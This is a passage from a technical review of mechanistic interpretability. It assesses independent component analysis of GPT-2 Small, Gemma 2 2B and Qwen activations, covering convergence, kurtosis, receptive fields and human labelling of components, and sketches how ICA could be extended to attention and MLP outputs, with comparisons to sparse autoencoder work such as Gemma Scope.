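so the two terms of the FastICA step cancel exactly. At a sparse source like the one in the earlier example, which is zero 95% of the time, the step returns $-0.73\,w$, which is a strong signal. (The minus sign flips the vector at every step, which is why the stopping rule ignores signs.) In a Gaussian direction, the step returns only sampling noise, with a length of about 0.02 for a million rows in 768 dimensions. Rescaling then stretches this noise to unit length and makes it the new direction. Such a component can drift or oscillate for a long time. It also disturbs the others, because the parallel version makes all the vectors orthogonal again after each step.

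Liu and Han therefore added a fallback. If a layer doesn't meet the strict rule within its iteration budget, they accept it if the 95th percentile of the measure is below the threshold. In GPT-2 Small, this means up to 38 of the 768 components can still be changing. They keep those components in the basis but flag them as unstable, and avoid relying on them for claims that depend on convergence.

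With a million raw states per layer and the strict rule, only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed, after 3,492 iterations in total. Row normalisation alone raised the number to 8, in 3,107 iterations, and the fallback alone raised it to 6. With both changes, 10 layers passed in 2,741 iterations. Normalisation matters more because it improves the fit itself, while the fallback relaxes the rule for passing.

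More accepted layers do not always mean better components. With only 1,000 rows per layer, 9 layers passed the strict rule after normalisation, one more than with a million rows. But with 1,000 points in 768 dimensions, ICA could find directions with high excess kurtosis even in pure Gaussian noise. A direction aimed at a single whitened row would give that row a score of about 28, which alone would raise the direction's excess kurtosis to nearly 590. With a million rows, a direction chosen this way would have an excess kurtosis of only about 0.6.

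When a layer fails both rules, Liu and Han halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16. Standard implementations of FastICA reduce the number of components by keeping only the directions of largest variance, so a feature that carries little variance can be lost before the search begins. Many layers passed at full width, but Gemma 2 2B seems to have needed many refits. Its width is 2,304, yet none of the 47 components that annotators later drew at random from its layers is numbered above 890, which would be almost impossible if most layers had 2,304 components.

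The fits available for download use different settings. According to the model card *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2*, the GPT-2 Small fit uses all 5,468,216 tokens of the dataset and keeps 768 components at every layer after exactly 20 iterations each, for a total of 240 iterations, compared with 2,741 in the experiment above. According to *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, the Gemma fit uses a million tokens and keeps 2,304 components at every layer after exactly 50 iterations. It also excludes the artificial token at the start of each document from the fitting sample, which removes one likely source of outliers.

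The iteration count is the same at every layer, which suggests that each fit ran for a fixed number of iterations rather than until it met a stopping criterion. Neither card includes information on whether the components had converged, so anyone using these fits should check convergence first. The published study's labels cannot be applied to these fits by matching component numbers.

By the end of August 2026, the collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, also included fits for Qwen 3.5 2B Base and the larger Qwen 3.5 9B Base. Liu and Han also offer a tutorial for one layer of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Memory limits how much further the fits can scale because, as ICA Lens acknowledges, the current pipeline loads the whole activation matrix at once. A million Gemma states take about 9 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A post dated 9 November 2026 on *The Residual Stream*,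 the blog of the feature-browsing platform Neuronpedia, has ICA Lens in its title. Wider use would be valuable, since most of the published evidence about the method comes from its developers.

### How non-Gaussian the components are

Liu and Han checked whether the fits had found strongly non-Gaussian directions, which FastICA is designed to find. At each layer, they projected a million row-normalised states onto 32,768 random directions, the decoder directions of public SAEs and the ICA reading directions, then computed the excess kurtosis of every projection. In all three models, the random projections were close to Gaussian. Projections onto the SAE directions had clearly heavier tails, and those onto the ICA directions had the heaviest.

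The comparison does not show that ICA finds better features than an SAE. FastICA searches for non-Gaussian projections, so it should score higher on non-Gaussianity. The comparison also projects onto ICA's reading directions but the SAE's writing directions. Projecting onto a latent's writing direction mixes in other latents with overlapping directions, and the mixture looks more Gaussian than the latent's own activation. A latent that is active on one token in 1,000, always at the same strength, has an excess kurtosis of about 995, while the highest value among 150 ICA components that annotators sampled at random was 298.

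The SAE result is more informative than the ICA result because SAE training doesn't reward kurtosis directly. The decoder directions still have heavy tails, despite the interference. This supports the assumption behind the approach that meaningful directions tend to be non-Gaussian.

### How much context a component needs

A component could have heavy tails because it responds to one word or to a topic that comes up in a few documents. To tell these cases apart, Liu and Han define an effective receptive field (ERF), which measures how much of the preceding text the model must be given for a component to respond as it did in the full document.

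For component $j$, they find its highest score in absolute value and collect the examples that have the same sign and more than half that score. This usually gives about 20 examples, which form the set $\mathcal{E}_j$. For each one, they run the model on just the last $k$ tokens, starting with $k = 1$, and examine the final token. The component counts as recovered if it is among the 15 strongest there and has kept its sign. If $k^*(e)$ is the smallest $k$ that recovers it in example $e$, then

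$$\mathrm{ERF}(j) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_j|} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_j} k^*(e).$$

The search ends at 11 tokens, and an example that is still unrecovered counts as 11.

A component at layer 0, the first layer of GPT-2 Small, responds to the word *after* and has an ERF of 1.0. Another, at layer 8, responds when a text repeats the format of an earlier section header and has an ERF of 7.7. Most components in early layers depend on a single token, but some depend on context. Later layers have more context-dependent components and still have many single-token ones. Components with the largest receptive fields are often most common in the middle layers.

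Components with higher kurtosis tend to need less context. The rank correlation between kurtosis and ERF was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. This may explain why Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that latents with higher kurtosis got better automated interpretability scores. If a component fires on one word, every top example contains that word, so a person or a language model can easily describe the component. If it depends on something eight tokens earlier, the trigger may be hard to spot. Liu and Han present the link between kurtosis and ERF only as a correlation, but it suggests that the method is biased, since a search for heavy tails will tend to favour components for single words over components for broader context.

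The ERF is a rough measure. It gives how much text is enough to produce a response, which can be much less than the text that normally contributes to it. A component for video-game talk at layer 10 has an ERF of only 3.2, presumably because a few words of jargon are enough to establish the topic. Averaging can also mislead. If one token is enough in half of the examples and the component is never recovered in the other half, the ERF is 6, the same as for a pattern that always takes six tokens. Cutting the text moves the target token towards the beginning, and with $k = 1$ it becomes the first token, where outlier states are common. ICA Lens describes the ERF as a heuristic and proposes comparing different criteria for recovery.

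### Can people label the components?

The best evidence for interpretability comes from a random sample, which is a much harder test than hand-picked examples. Annotators drew 50 converged components at random from each model and labelled only the side of each, positive or negative, with its most extreme score. After reading the top examples, they proposed a label, then wrote sentences that should activate the component and closely matched ones that should not. They revised the label if the scores didn't fit it.

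The video-game component scored 21.5 at a token in a sentence of advice about when to fight a dragon, higher than any other component at that token. In a sentence with the same grammar about not leaving before dinner, it scored 0.2 and ranked 634th. So the component responds to the subject rather than the sentence structure. The component for *after* scored −22.4 in a sentence about going outside after finishing homework. Replacing *after* with *when* changed its score to −1.0.

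The annotators labeled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium confidence and 7 with low confidence. They could not find a reliable label for the other 8. The high-confidence share is therefore 85%, or between 79% and 90% after allowing for sampling error.

Some components in that share are more interesting than others. Of the 143 that the annotators assigned a type, 54 respond mainly to a particular word and 11 to a surface form such as an initial letter. A detector for the word *after* is easy to build without ICA. Another 33 respond to short phrases and 20 to sentence-level patterns. The remaining 25 respond to, among other things, topics, positions in a document and more conditional patterns, such as a reference back to one of two alternatives just introduced in the text. These 25 are more impressive, and there are enough of them to show that ICA finds more than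 individual words.

The annotators were confident about their labels for 126 of the 140 components with an excess kurtosis above 1.2, but for only one of the ten components at or below that value. Of the other nine, they labeled three with low confidence and could not label six. One would expect this if some directions in a full basis are close to Gaussian and therefore more or less arbitrary. Kurtosis takes little compute and could serve as a filter, though an imperfect one. One Gemma component with a kurtosis of 75 responds to apostrophes in a pattern that nobody could identify.

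A second expert then audited the 127 labels in which the annotators had high confidence. The auditor reviewed each label and its evidence, wrote new sentences to test the label, and scored it from 0 to 10. The audit supported 121 labels and partly supported the other 6, and 112 scored at least 8. The auditor often made labels more precise, for example by changing "Scientific research, Citation" to the full stop at the end of a title in a reference list.

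The second audit is weaker evidence than it appears from these numbers. The auditor saw each label before testing it and could rewrite it afterwards, so the audit shows that the labels are defensible, but not that a second person would have arrived at them independently. Liu and Han call the audit independent, but they describe the people involved only as experts, so it isn't clear whether any of them had a stake in the outcome. The sample also excluded components that had not converged. The labels rest mostly on the highest scores, and the annotators examined middle-range examples only when the pattern was ambiguous, so a label could miss unrelated things that a component responds to at moderate scores.

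The largest gap is that nobody applied the same protocol to SAE latents, random directions or principal components (the directions of greatest variance). Without the SAE comparison, we can't tell from the 85% whether ICA components are easier or harder to interpret than SAE latents. Liu and Han compare the two methods on automated benchmarks, but those involve no human labels. Testing random directions or principal components would show how much of the success is due to ICA, since top examples from an arbitrary direction can look coherent to a person who is searching for a pattern. The audits show only that a person who picks a converged component at random can usually write a short description of it that survives some deliberate attempts to refute it.

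### One word in four places

A label describes a component on its own. To see how components combine at a single token, Liu and Han wrote a short paragraph in which the word *bank* occurs four times. A woman named Maya visits a bank to deposit a check, later sits on the bank of a river, and then reflects that the same word has followed her all day, with one more mention of each sense. In GPT-2 Small, these were the three strongest components at each *bank* after layer 8:

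| Meaning of *bank* | Words just before it | Strongest components, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, first mention | "Maya stopped at the" | Financial; Place, Building; early position in the document |
| River, first mention | "sitting on the grassy" | Water; follows "on"; Financial |
| Financial, second mention | "first a" | Financial; follows "a"; Place, Building |
| River, second mention | "then a" | Place, Building; follows "a"; Financial |

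All four columns of components are identical in the token embeddings, because the embedding depends only on the word, and the differences arise in the layers. No component represents a river bank specifically. At the first river mention, the model has components for water and location. By layer 10, the two strongest components concern sitting and body movement, and the financial components are no longer among the five strongest.

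At the second river mention, components for departments and investment are still among the five strongest at layer 10. A financial reading is reasonable at that point, because the preceding text has just mentioned a bank with counters, accounts and vaults, and the phrase that identifies this *bank* as a river bank comes after the word. The components look like a mistake only if one judges them using text the model has not yet processed.

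Components can also stay active over several tokens. At layer 6, a component that the annotators labelled as financial stays near zero throughout a sentence about studying in a library. In the sentence about Maya's errand, it rises at *bank* and remains active around *deposit*, *check*, *withdraw* and *cash*. It therefore seems to respond to the financial context rather than to a particular word.

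These examples illustrate the method but don't test it, because Liu and Han chose the paragraph and show only the strongest components at each token. The results are less tidy in Gemma 2 2B, where many of the strongest components in the middle and later layers have a question mark instead of a label.

The layer-by-layer display can also make components look more continuous across layers than the fits justify. Each layer has its own ICA fit, so "Financial" at layer 4 and "Financial" at layer 8 are separate components with the same name. The interactive explorer links components in neighbouring layers when their directions have a high cosine similarity. These links help an analyst follow a pattern through the model, but they do not give the layers a common basis.

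To find out whether a layer wrote along a particular direction, one has to examine the layer's update, because a score can change from one layer to the next even when the second layer adds nothing along that direction. Suppose a state has 3 units along a finance direction and 4 units along a second, orthogonal direction. Its length is 5, so row normalisation makes its value along the finance direction 0.6. If the next layer adds 12 units along a third orthogonal direction, the length becomes 13 and the normalised value falls to 0.23. Whitening then rescales the data differently at each layer, which can change the score further.

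## Independent components of MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual updates

Liu and Han describe fitting ICA to layer updates as a lightweight counterpart to the SAE collections that already cover every layer of some models. On their ICA Lens project page, they add that such a fit could show how directions emerge, persist or disappear through the model. They report no such fit, and none appears to have come out since June 2026. Barez and colleagues mention none in their survey's section on ICA. The claims below about ICA on updates therefore come from algebra and invented numbers, and the measurements come from studies that examined layer outputs with other methods.

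### What a state can hide

Suppose a layer writes a signal along a direction $r$. The signal is usually near zero and occasionally large, with variance 1 and excess kurtosis 50. Before the layer runs, the state already varies along $r$ as a Gaussian with variance 9, independent of the signal. Variances and fourth cumulants both add up, so after the layer the state has variance 10 and fourth cumulant 50 along $r$, and its excess kurtosis is $50/10^2 = 0.5$. The update still has 50. In general, if the signal supplies a fraction $f$ of the state's variance,

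$$\kappa_{\text{state}} = f^2\,\kappa_{\text{signal}} .$$

Liu and Han's annotators could rarely label a state component with confidence if its excess kurtosis was 1.2 or less. In the example, the excess kurtosis along $r$ would exceed 1.2 only if the signal supplied more than 15% of the variance in that direction.

The state does not always hide this much. ICA can read along a different direction from the one the layer writes along, and will do so if the background is quieter there. Let the signal have variance $\sigma^2$ and the Gaussian background have covariance $\Sigma$. The best linear reading then gives

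$$f = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}, \qquad \rho = \sigma^2\, r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r .$$

If the background has variance 9 in every direction, $\rho$ is $1/9$ and $f$ is 0.1, as before. If instead $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the background has variance 9 along the first axis but only 0.1 along the second, $\rho$ is 6.44, $f$ is 0.87, and a reading that relies mostly on the second axis has a kurtosis of about 37. An update therefore has the clearest advantage when the existing state has high variance along every axis on which the new signal has a component.

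### When a layer responds to what is already there

The calculation assumed that the update is independent of the state, but a layer computes its update from the state. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured the dependence in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They trained separate SAEs on the states after layer 7, the MLP output of layer 8 and the states after layer 8. They then removed a latent from the incoming state and recorded the change in a paired latent in the MLP output. In 3,765 of 4,096 pairs, the second latent fell by at least two of its own standard deviations, and the median effect was 40.6 standard deviations.

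The 4,096 pairs had ranked highest in a search for interactions, so the result is weak evidence about a typical pair. Two standard deviations is also a low threshold for a rarely active latent. For a latent active on one token in 1,000, always at the same strength, it is only about 6% of that strength. Still, a median effect of 40 is hard to reconcile with independence.

When the update depends on the state, a component can represent the removal of a feature. For example, if a layer removes a finance feature whenever it is present, ICA fitted to the update will find a component that is active on financial texts. Because the component's sign is arbitrary, the component alone doesn't show whether the layer removes the feature or adds it. An annotator reading the top examples would label it "finance", which gives the correct topic but wrongly suggests that the layer adds the feature.

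One can tell the cases apart by comparing the component's score with what the layer received. Let $R_i$ be the component's row of the reading map, $p = R_i h_{l-1}$ the amount already present, and $q = R_i u_l$ the amount added. The slope of $q$ on $p$ is

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)} .$$

A slope of $-1$ means that, on average, the layer cancels its input along the component. A slope near zero means there is no linear relation, and a positive slope means the layer amplifies its input. An MLP's input also includes the attention output of the same layer, so for an MLP output $p$ should be $R_i(h_{l-1}+a_l)$.

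Deletion can also reverse the advantage of updates over states. In the earlier example, the signal has kurtosis 50 and the background $b$ has variance 9. If the layer also removes 90% of the background, the update along $r$ is the signal minus $0.9b$, with variance 8.29 and a kurtosis of about 0.7. The remaining state is the signal plus $0.1b$, with variance 1.09 and a kurtosis of about 42. The signal is then easier to detect in the state than in the update, so an analyst would want to fit both.

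Some evidence suggests that layers work against each other in this way. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, studied a direction that separates true from false statements in 14 models. In the layer where the direction separates them best, attention contributes more to it than the MLP does, and one layer later the MLP writes against it. Removing the part of that MLP's output parallel to the direction made truth easier to read again in 17 of 18 interventions, while removing a random direction made no difference.

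### MLP outputs

For MLP outputs, one centres and whitens $m_l$ and then runs FastICA, as for states. Since an MLP output already has known parts, one can also examine how each component relates to them.

Write the sum over neurons as $m_l = b + \sum_j g_j w_j$, with activations $g_j$ and output vectors $w_j$. If $\bar g_j$ is the average activation of neuron $j$, the score of component $i$ is

$$s_i = R_i(m_l - \bar m_l) = \sum_j (g_j - \bar g_j)\,(R_i \cdot w_j).$$

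The second factor depends only on the weights and the fitted reading map, so an analyst can compute it once for every neuron. If three neurons exceed their average activations by 4, 3 and 2, and their factors are 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, they contribute 2.0, 1.2 and −0.6 to the score, for a total of 2.6. The contributions add up exactly to the score, and they show whether a component's score comes mainly from one neuron or from hundreds.

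In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same sum for another purpose. They project each neuron's contribution onto the direction of the whole update at that token, so that the signed shares add up to the update's length, and then look for neurons whose share is consistently large on code or mathematics. The update's direction changes from token to token, whereas an ICA component's direction is fixed, so the component can be labelled, but its direction must first be found by fitting ICA.

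A component that matches a single neuron adds nothing new. If a neuron is rarely active and its output vector overlaps little with the others, its activation is a heavy-tailed source and ICA will tend to return it. A high cosine between a component's writing direction and the nearest neuron output vector $w_j$ would reveal such a match. The interesting components would combine several neurons and have a clearer meaning than any of them. An evaluation should therefore compare the labels of components with the labels of the neurons they combine.

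One could also fit ICA to the activations $g$ inside the MLP, but the result would differ. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP and only 768 dimensions in its residual stream, so many activation patterns produce the same output. A fit to $g$ could therefore find components whose effects cancel in the MLP's output. A fit to $m_l$ finds only differences that reach the residual stream, but it does not identify which activation pattern produced them.

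### Attention outputs

At every position, each attention head produces a vector, which has 64 numbers in GPT-2 Small. The layer joins the vectors from its 12 heads into one vector $z$, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds a constant vector to get the attention output $a_l$. ICA can take each head's vector, $z$ or $a_l$ as its data.

In theory, fitting ICA to $z$ or to $a_l$ gives equivalent results when $W_O$ is square and invertible, because ICA is equivariant under invertible linear maps. SAEs lack this property, so their developers have had to choose between the two. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, uses $z$, while Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, uses $a_l$.

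In practice, $W_O$ squeezes some directions almost flat. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this by effective rank, a count of dimensions that gives less weight to the weak ones. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the centred data, which are proportional to the standard deviations along its principal directions, then

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

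Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. Singular values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75. The study puts attention outputs at about 60% of the full width and MLP outputs and states at about 90%. Its figures for the middle layers of several models vary more than that:

| Model and text | Width | Attention output | MLP output | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English | 768 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
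| Pythia-160M, mixed English | 768 | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row, so this difference looks general. But in Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen3-8B on code, the state has the lowest effective rank of the three, perhaps because a few directions with very large variance dominate it. So it isn't safe to assume that a state is always close to full rank.

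Low effective rank makes whitening riskier. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a quarter of the singular values of the attention output are less than 1% of the largest. Whitening has to stretch those directions, which number about 1,000, more than 100 times as much as the strongest one. This is a problem because stored activations contain rounding errors, and whitening magnifies the errors in the weak directions too. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 256 directions of the attention output have no variance at all, because the 8 heads produce 256 numbers each, or 2,048 in total, while the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. An analyst must remove those directions before whitening.

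The number of directions to keep is a matter of judgement. For the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Wang, Ge and colleagues found that keeping the strongest 39.1% of directions, about 1,600, recovers over 99% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing the attention output. For MLP outputs, the same recovery takes 95.3% of directions. Keeping only the 1,600 attention directions would make the fit smaller and more stable, but it could discard a rare, low-variance feature, and a recovery score averaged over all tokens would barely change.

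Fitting $z$ partly avoids this problem. The variance of the attention output along any direction is the product of two factors: how much the heads' vectors vary along the corresponding direction and how much $W_O$ stretches it. According to the analysis by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the heads determine the strong end of the spectrum, while $W_O$ is mainly responsible for the decline at the weak end. The abstract of the conference version of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* attributes the low rank to overlap between the subspaces that different heads write to. $z$ should therefore be easier to whiten than the attention output. However, a component of $z$ can look interesting and have almost no effect because $W_O$ suppresses it. Since scores have unit variance, the length of $W_O D_i$, where $D_i$ is the component's writing direction in $z$, gives the typical size of what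 the component adds to the residual stream. It therefore makes sense to rank components by this length before labelling them.

Fitting each head separately keeps the problem small (64 dimensions in GPT-2 Small) and ties each component to one head, but it cannot find a signal that several heads write together. A joint fit to $z$ can find such a signal, and one can still split its scores by head because each row of the reading map consists of 12 blocks, one per head.

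The split can go further. As *Contribution Weights* (2026) sets out, an attention output is a sum over heads and over source positions. Each head takes a weighted average of the inputs at the current and earlier positions, then applies a fixed low-rank map. With a reading map fitted to $a_l$, the score of component $i$ at position $t$ is therefore

$$s_i(t) = \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le t} \alpha^{(h)}_{tj}\; R_i\, W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)} x_j + \text{constant},$$

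where $\alpha^{(h)}_{tj}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$, and $x_j$ is the normalised input there. For the induction head described earlier, a component active at the second B should get most of its score from one head and one source position, the earlier C. The formula does not explain why the head attended to C. It does say where the information came from, which a component of the state cannot.

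### The whole update

A fit to the whole update $u_l = a_l + m_l$ treats the layer as a single step. Its scores split exactly between the two sublayers, because for a fixed reading map

$$R_i(u_l - \bar u_l) = R_i(a_l - \bar a_l) + R_i(m_l - \bar m_l).$$

A fit to the sum $u_l$ can miss features that attention and the MLP partly cancel. If attention adds 5 units of a feature and the MLP subtracts 4, only 1 remains in the sum, and other variation may hide it. The formula for $f$ also applies here, with one sublayer as the signal and the other as the background. It is therefore better to start with separate fits to $a_l$ and $m_l$. A fit to $u_l$ is useful for finding the net change.

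Some newer models do not accumulate all layer updates with equal weight in a single state, so the state-update identity fails for them. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes one such design, attention residuals from the Kimi team, in which each layer's input is a weighted average of the token embedding and all earlier layer outputs. The weights differ between layers and depend on the outputs themselves. ICA can still decompose each layer's output. Multiplying a component's score by the weight a later layer gives that output shows how much of the component the later layer receives.

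### Normalisation and rounding

Row normalisation, which made fits to states converge, stops the components of an update from adding up to the whole. For example, if $a_l = (3, 0)$ and $m_l = (0, 4)$, then $u_l = (3, 4)$. Dividing each vector by its own length gives $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the first two do not sum to the third. The contributions of neurons, heads and layers stop adding up for the same reason.

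A second problem is that row normalisation scales every update to the same length, so tokens where the layer changes the residual stream very little count as much as tokens where it changes it a great deal. This is less of a problem for states, which are rarely close to zero.

A safer choice is to divide every vector at a given token by one common number, such as the length of the state entering the layer. The attention and MLP parts then still add up to the residual update, because all the terms are scaled by the same factor. To compare several layers, the same number must be used at all of them. Another option is to exclude outliers, as Wang, Ge and colleagues do with vectors whose length is more than five standard deviations from the mean.

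Gemma 2 models normalise each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the normalised vector is the one that counts as the output. A program that records the output before normalisation will collect vectors that the model never adds. The normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Neuron contributions remain additive at each token if the same division and constants are applied to all of them. The division already gives almost every output the same length, apart from the effect of the learned constants, so row normalisation changes much less in these models.

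Computing updates by subtracting stored states can give very inaccurate results when the states are in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Between 64 and 128, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.5. If a coordinate of the state is 100 and a layer adds 0.2, the new value rounds back to 100 and the difference is 0. If the layer adds 0.3, the new value rounds to 100.5 and the difference is 0.5.

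ICA is particularly vulnerable to this error because rounding creates heavy tails. Suppose the true update to that coordinate is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, and so has zero excess kurtosis. The recorded difference is 0.5 or −0.5 on the 1.2% of tokens where the update exceeds 0.25 in size, and zero on the rest. The recorded values therefore have an excess kurtosis of about 78, and ICA would return this coordinate as one of its best components even though the true update is Gaussian.

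The remedy is to run the model in 32-bit precision and record $a_l$ and $m_l$ directly, before the addition. Their sum should equal the difference between the two states. A mismatch indicates the wrong recording site, a missing normalisation or too little precision.

### Testing a fit

The components also need their own tests. The first is to measure kurtosis on held-out data. If FastICA has fit a component to a few unusual tokens, its kurtosis will drop sharply on new text, while the kurtosis of a real source will stay roughly the same.

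The new text should come from different documents, because tokens in the same document are not independent samples. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) found that, in the middle layers of 14 models, the variation in states between positions within a single prompt was concentrated in a few dominant patterns. The study measured states on multiple-choice questions, but updates computed from such states may well be similarly concentrated. If so, a million tokens would amount to far fewer independent observations, and a random split by token would put near-duplicates on both sides.

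A comparison with random directions matters more for updates than it did for states. Random projections of row-normalised states were close to Gaussian, but those of raw updates may not be, because a layer can write much more at some tokens than at others. Suppose the update is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a factor $c$ that varies from token to token. Every projection then has an excess kurtosis of

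$$3\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[c^4]}{\mathbb{E}[c^2]^2} - 1\right).$$

If $c$ is 10 on a tenth of tokens and 1 on the rest, this is about 22. A component with a kurtosis of 22 would then be no different from a random direction, even though the value looks high. The kurtosis of random directions comes from the layer's uneven activity alone, so a component's kurtosis has to exceed that level, not just zero.

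The third test is to remove the component from the update and run the remaining layers. Replacing $u_l$ with $u_l - s_i D_i$ sets the score to its average and leaves the other scores unchanged. This removes only what the layer added, so anything earlier layers wrote along the same direction stays in the state. If the component represents a deletion, removing it should restore the deleted feature, so the test directly checks the slope $\beta$. The effect on next-token predictions should be large only where the score is large. As a control, one can subtract a random vector of the same norm at the same tokens.

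Droste and colleagues ran a test of this kind with SAE latents. They subtracted one latent's contribution from the MLP output of layer 8 in Pythia-160M, rebuilt the state and measured how much a chosen latent of the state changed. Of the 262,735 candidate combinations that had passed their filters on activation statistics, 38,125 (14.5%) showed a change of at least two standard deviations. Most of the candidates therefore failed a fairly lenient causal test, and there is no reason to expect statistics alone to be more reliable for ICA.

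### Whole features or fragments

Even a fit that passes these tests may not find interpretable components. Later layers take the running total of updates as input, regardless of which layer contributed what, so there is no obvious reason why a single layer should compute a whole feature. If layers refine features gradually, one update may contain only fragments that a person may not recognise.

Small fragments of a feature are not a problem for ICA, because kurtosis doesn't depend on scale. If ten layers each add a tenth of a feature, along the same direction and on the same tokens, every update contains a clean component with the same meaning as the full feature, at a tenth of its size.

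Noise makes the objection stronger. Suppose nine layers each add the signal from the first example, with variance 1 and kurtosis 50, but each also adds independent Gaussian noise with variance 9 along the same direction. Each update then has a kurtosis of 0.5. In the sum of all nine, the signal is nine times larger, so its variance is 81. The noise variances also add up to 81, which gives the sum a kurtosis of 12.5. The state is therefore a better place than a single update to look for a feature that arrives in pieces, though a single update is better if the feature arrives all at once. Fragments that point in different directions at different layers are harder still to find, and would require fitting several layers together.

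The evidence so far is mixed. In the experiment by Droste and colleagues, 88% of the strong effects involved a state latent whose direction had a cosine below 0.7 with both the earlier state latent and the MLP latent. In a partial check on the larger Gemma-3-4B, the share was 53.6%. MLP outputs thus often seem to change a feature without writing along its direction, as expected if they supply parts of features rather than complete ones. But when the MLP latent and the state latent pointed the same way in Pythia, removing the MLP latent strongly affected the state latent in 70.2% of cases, so some features seem to be written in a single step.

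The 88% may also be inflated, because the SAEs in the Pythia experiment keep only the strongest latents at each token, so removing one contribution can push an unrelated latent in or out of that set. ICA scores are linear, so they don't have this side effect. If neither fit uses row normalisation, removing component $i$ from an update changes component $k$ of the state after that layer by exactly $-s_i\,(R_k^{\text{state}} D_i)$, which one can calculate without rerunning the model.

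A more direct test would start from state components that already have reliable labels. Applying a component's reading row to every earlier update would show how much each layer contributed to the component's score. If one layer usually contributes most of the score, single updates contain nearly whole features and are worth fitting separately, but they are not worth it if, say, ten layers contribute a tenth each. The test requires only the published reading maps and the recorded updates, with no new ICA fit.

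## Learned sparse decompositions of the same layer outputs

Nobody seems to have fitted ICA to layer updates, but researchers have decomposed the same vectors with other methods, mostly sparse dictionaries. Like ICA, an SAE trained on a layer's output describes only the vector the layer added. Transcoders and parameter decomposition also use the layer's input or its weights, so they can describe how the layer computed that vector.

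### SAEs on attention outputs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on all 12 attention layers of GPT-2 Small and on one layer each of two other models. Their data were the vectors $z$ that join the outputs of all the heads before the output matrix $W_O$. With 12 heads, every decoder direction $d_i$ consists of 12 blocks, and the relative length of block $k$ indicates how much head $k$ contributes to the latent:

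$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert_2}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert_2} .$$

If two blocks have lengths 3 and 1 and the rest are zero, the first head has a share of 75%.

In GPT-2 Small, an average of 3 to 21 latents were active per token, depending on the layer. Replacing $z$ with its reconstruction recovered 76% to 99% of the loss, where zeroing $z$ counts as 0%. The team inspected 30 random latents per layer and judged 80% of them interpretable overall. The share ranged from 60% in one layer to 97% in three others, but with 30 latents the 60% figure has a margin of error of about 17 points. In the one layer of Gemma 2B that the team tested, 90 latents were active per token, the reconstructions recovered 75% of the loss, and 66% of the sampled latents were judged interpretable.

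Every model had latents that track the general topic, latents that track local context such as being inside a question, and latents that perform induction. One induction latent predicts *board* when *board* followed the current word earlier in the text, as when *black* appears again after *blackboard*. In a million tokens, Kissane and colleagues found 68 places that fit this pattern but where the latent did not activate. They read these cases and concluded that *board* was not the right prediction, often because the text gave stronger evidence for another word.

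They found hundreds of such latents, each for a different next token. ICA with a complete basis could not give every possible next token its own component, because GPT-2 Small has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and only 768 dimensions in its attention output. It would have to express "*board* comes next" as a combination of components, which might or might not be readable.

The team also examined the ten SAE latents with the highest share for each of the 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. They found that some of the seemingly redundant induction heads respond to long repeated passages and others to short ones.

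### Covering a whole model

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) extended this to every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with SAEs trained at three sites per layer: the concatenated attention head outputs, the MLP output after normalisation, and the state after the layer.

Their SAEs use the JumpReLU activation function, which gives every latent a learned threshold. It leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets values below it to zero. With a threshold of 1, an input of 0.8 gives 0 and an input of 3 gives 3. The loss penalises the number of active latents instead of their total size, which avoids the shrinkage seen in basic SAEs. Training uses an approximate gradient for this count.

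The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. Training them took over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes. Each SAE was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens, at least 4,000 times as many as the one million used in Liu and Han's experiments. Unlike a complete ICA basis, SAEs also leave part of the update that no latent describes.

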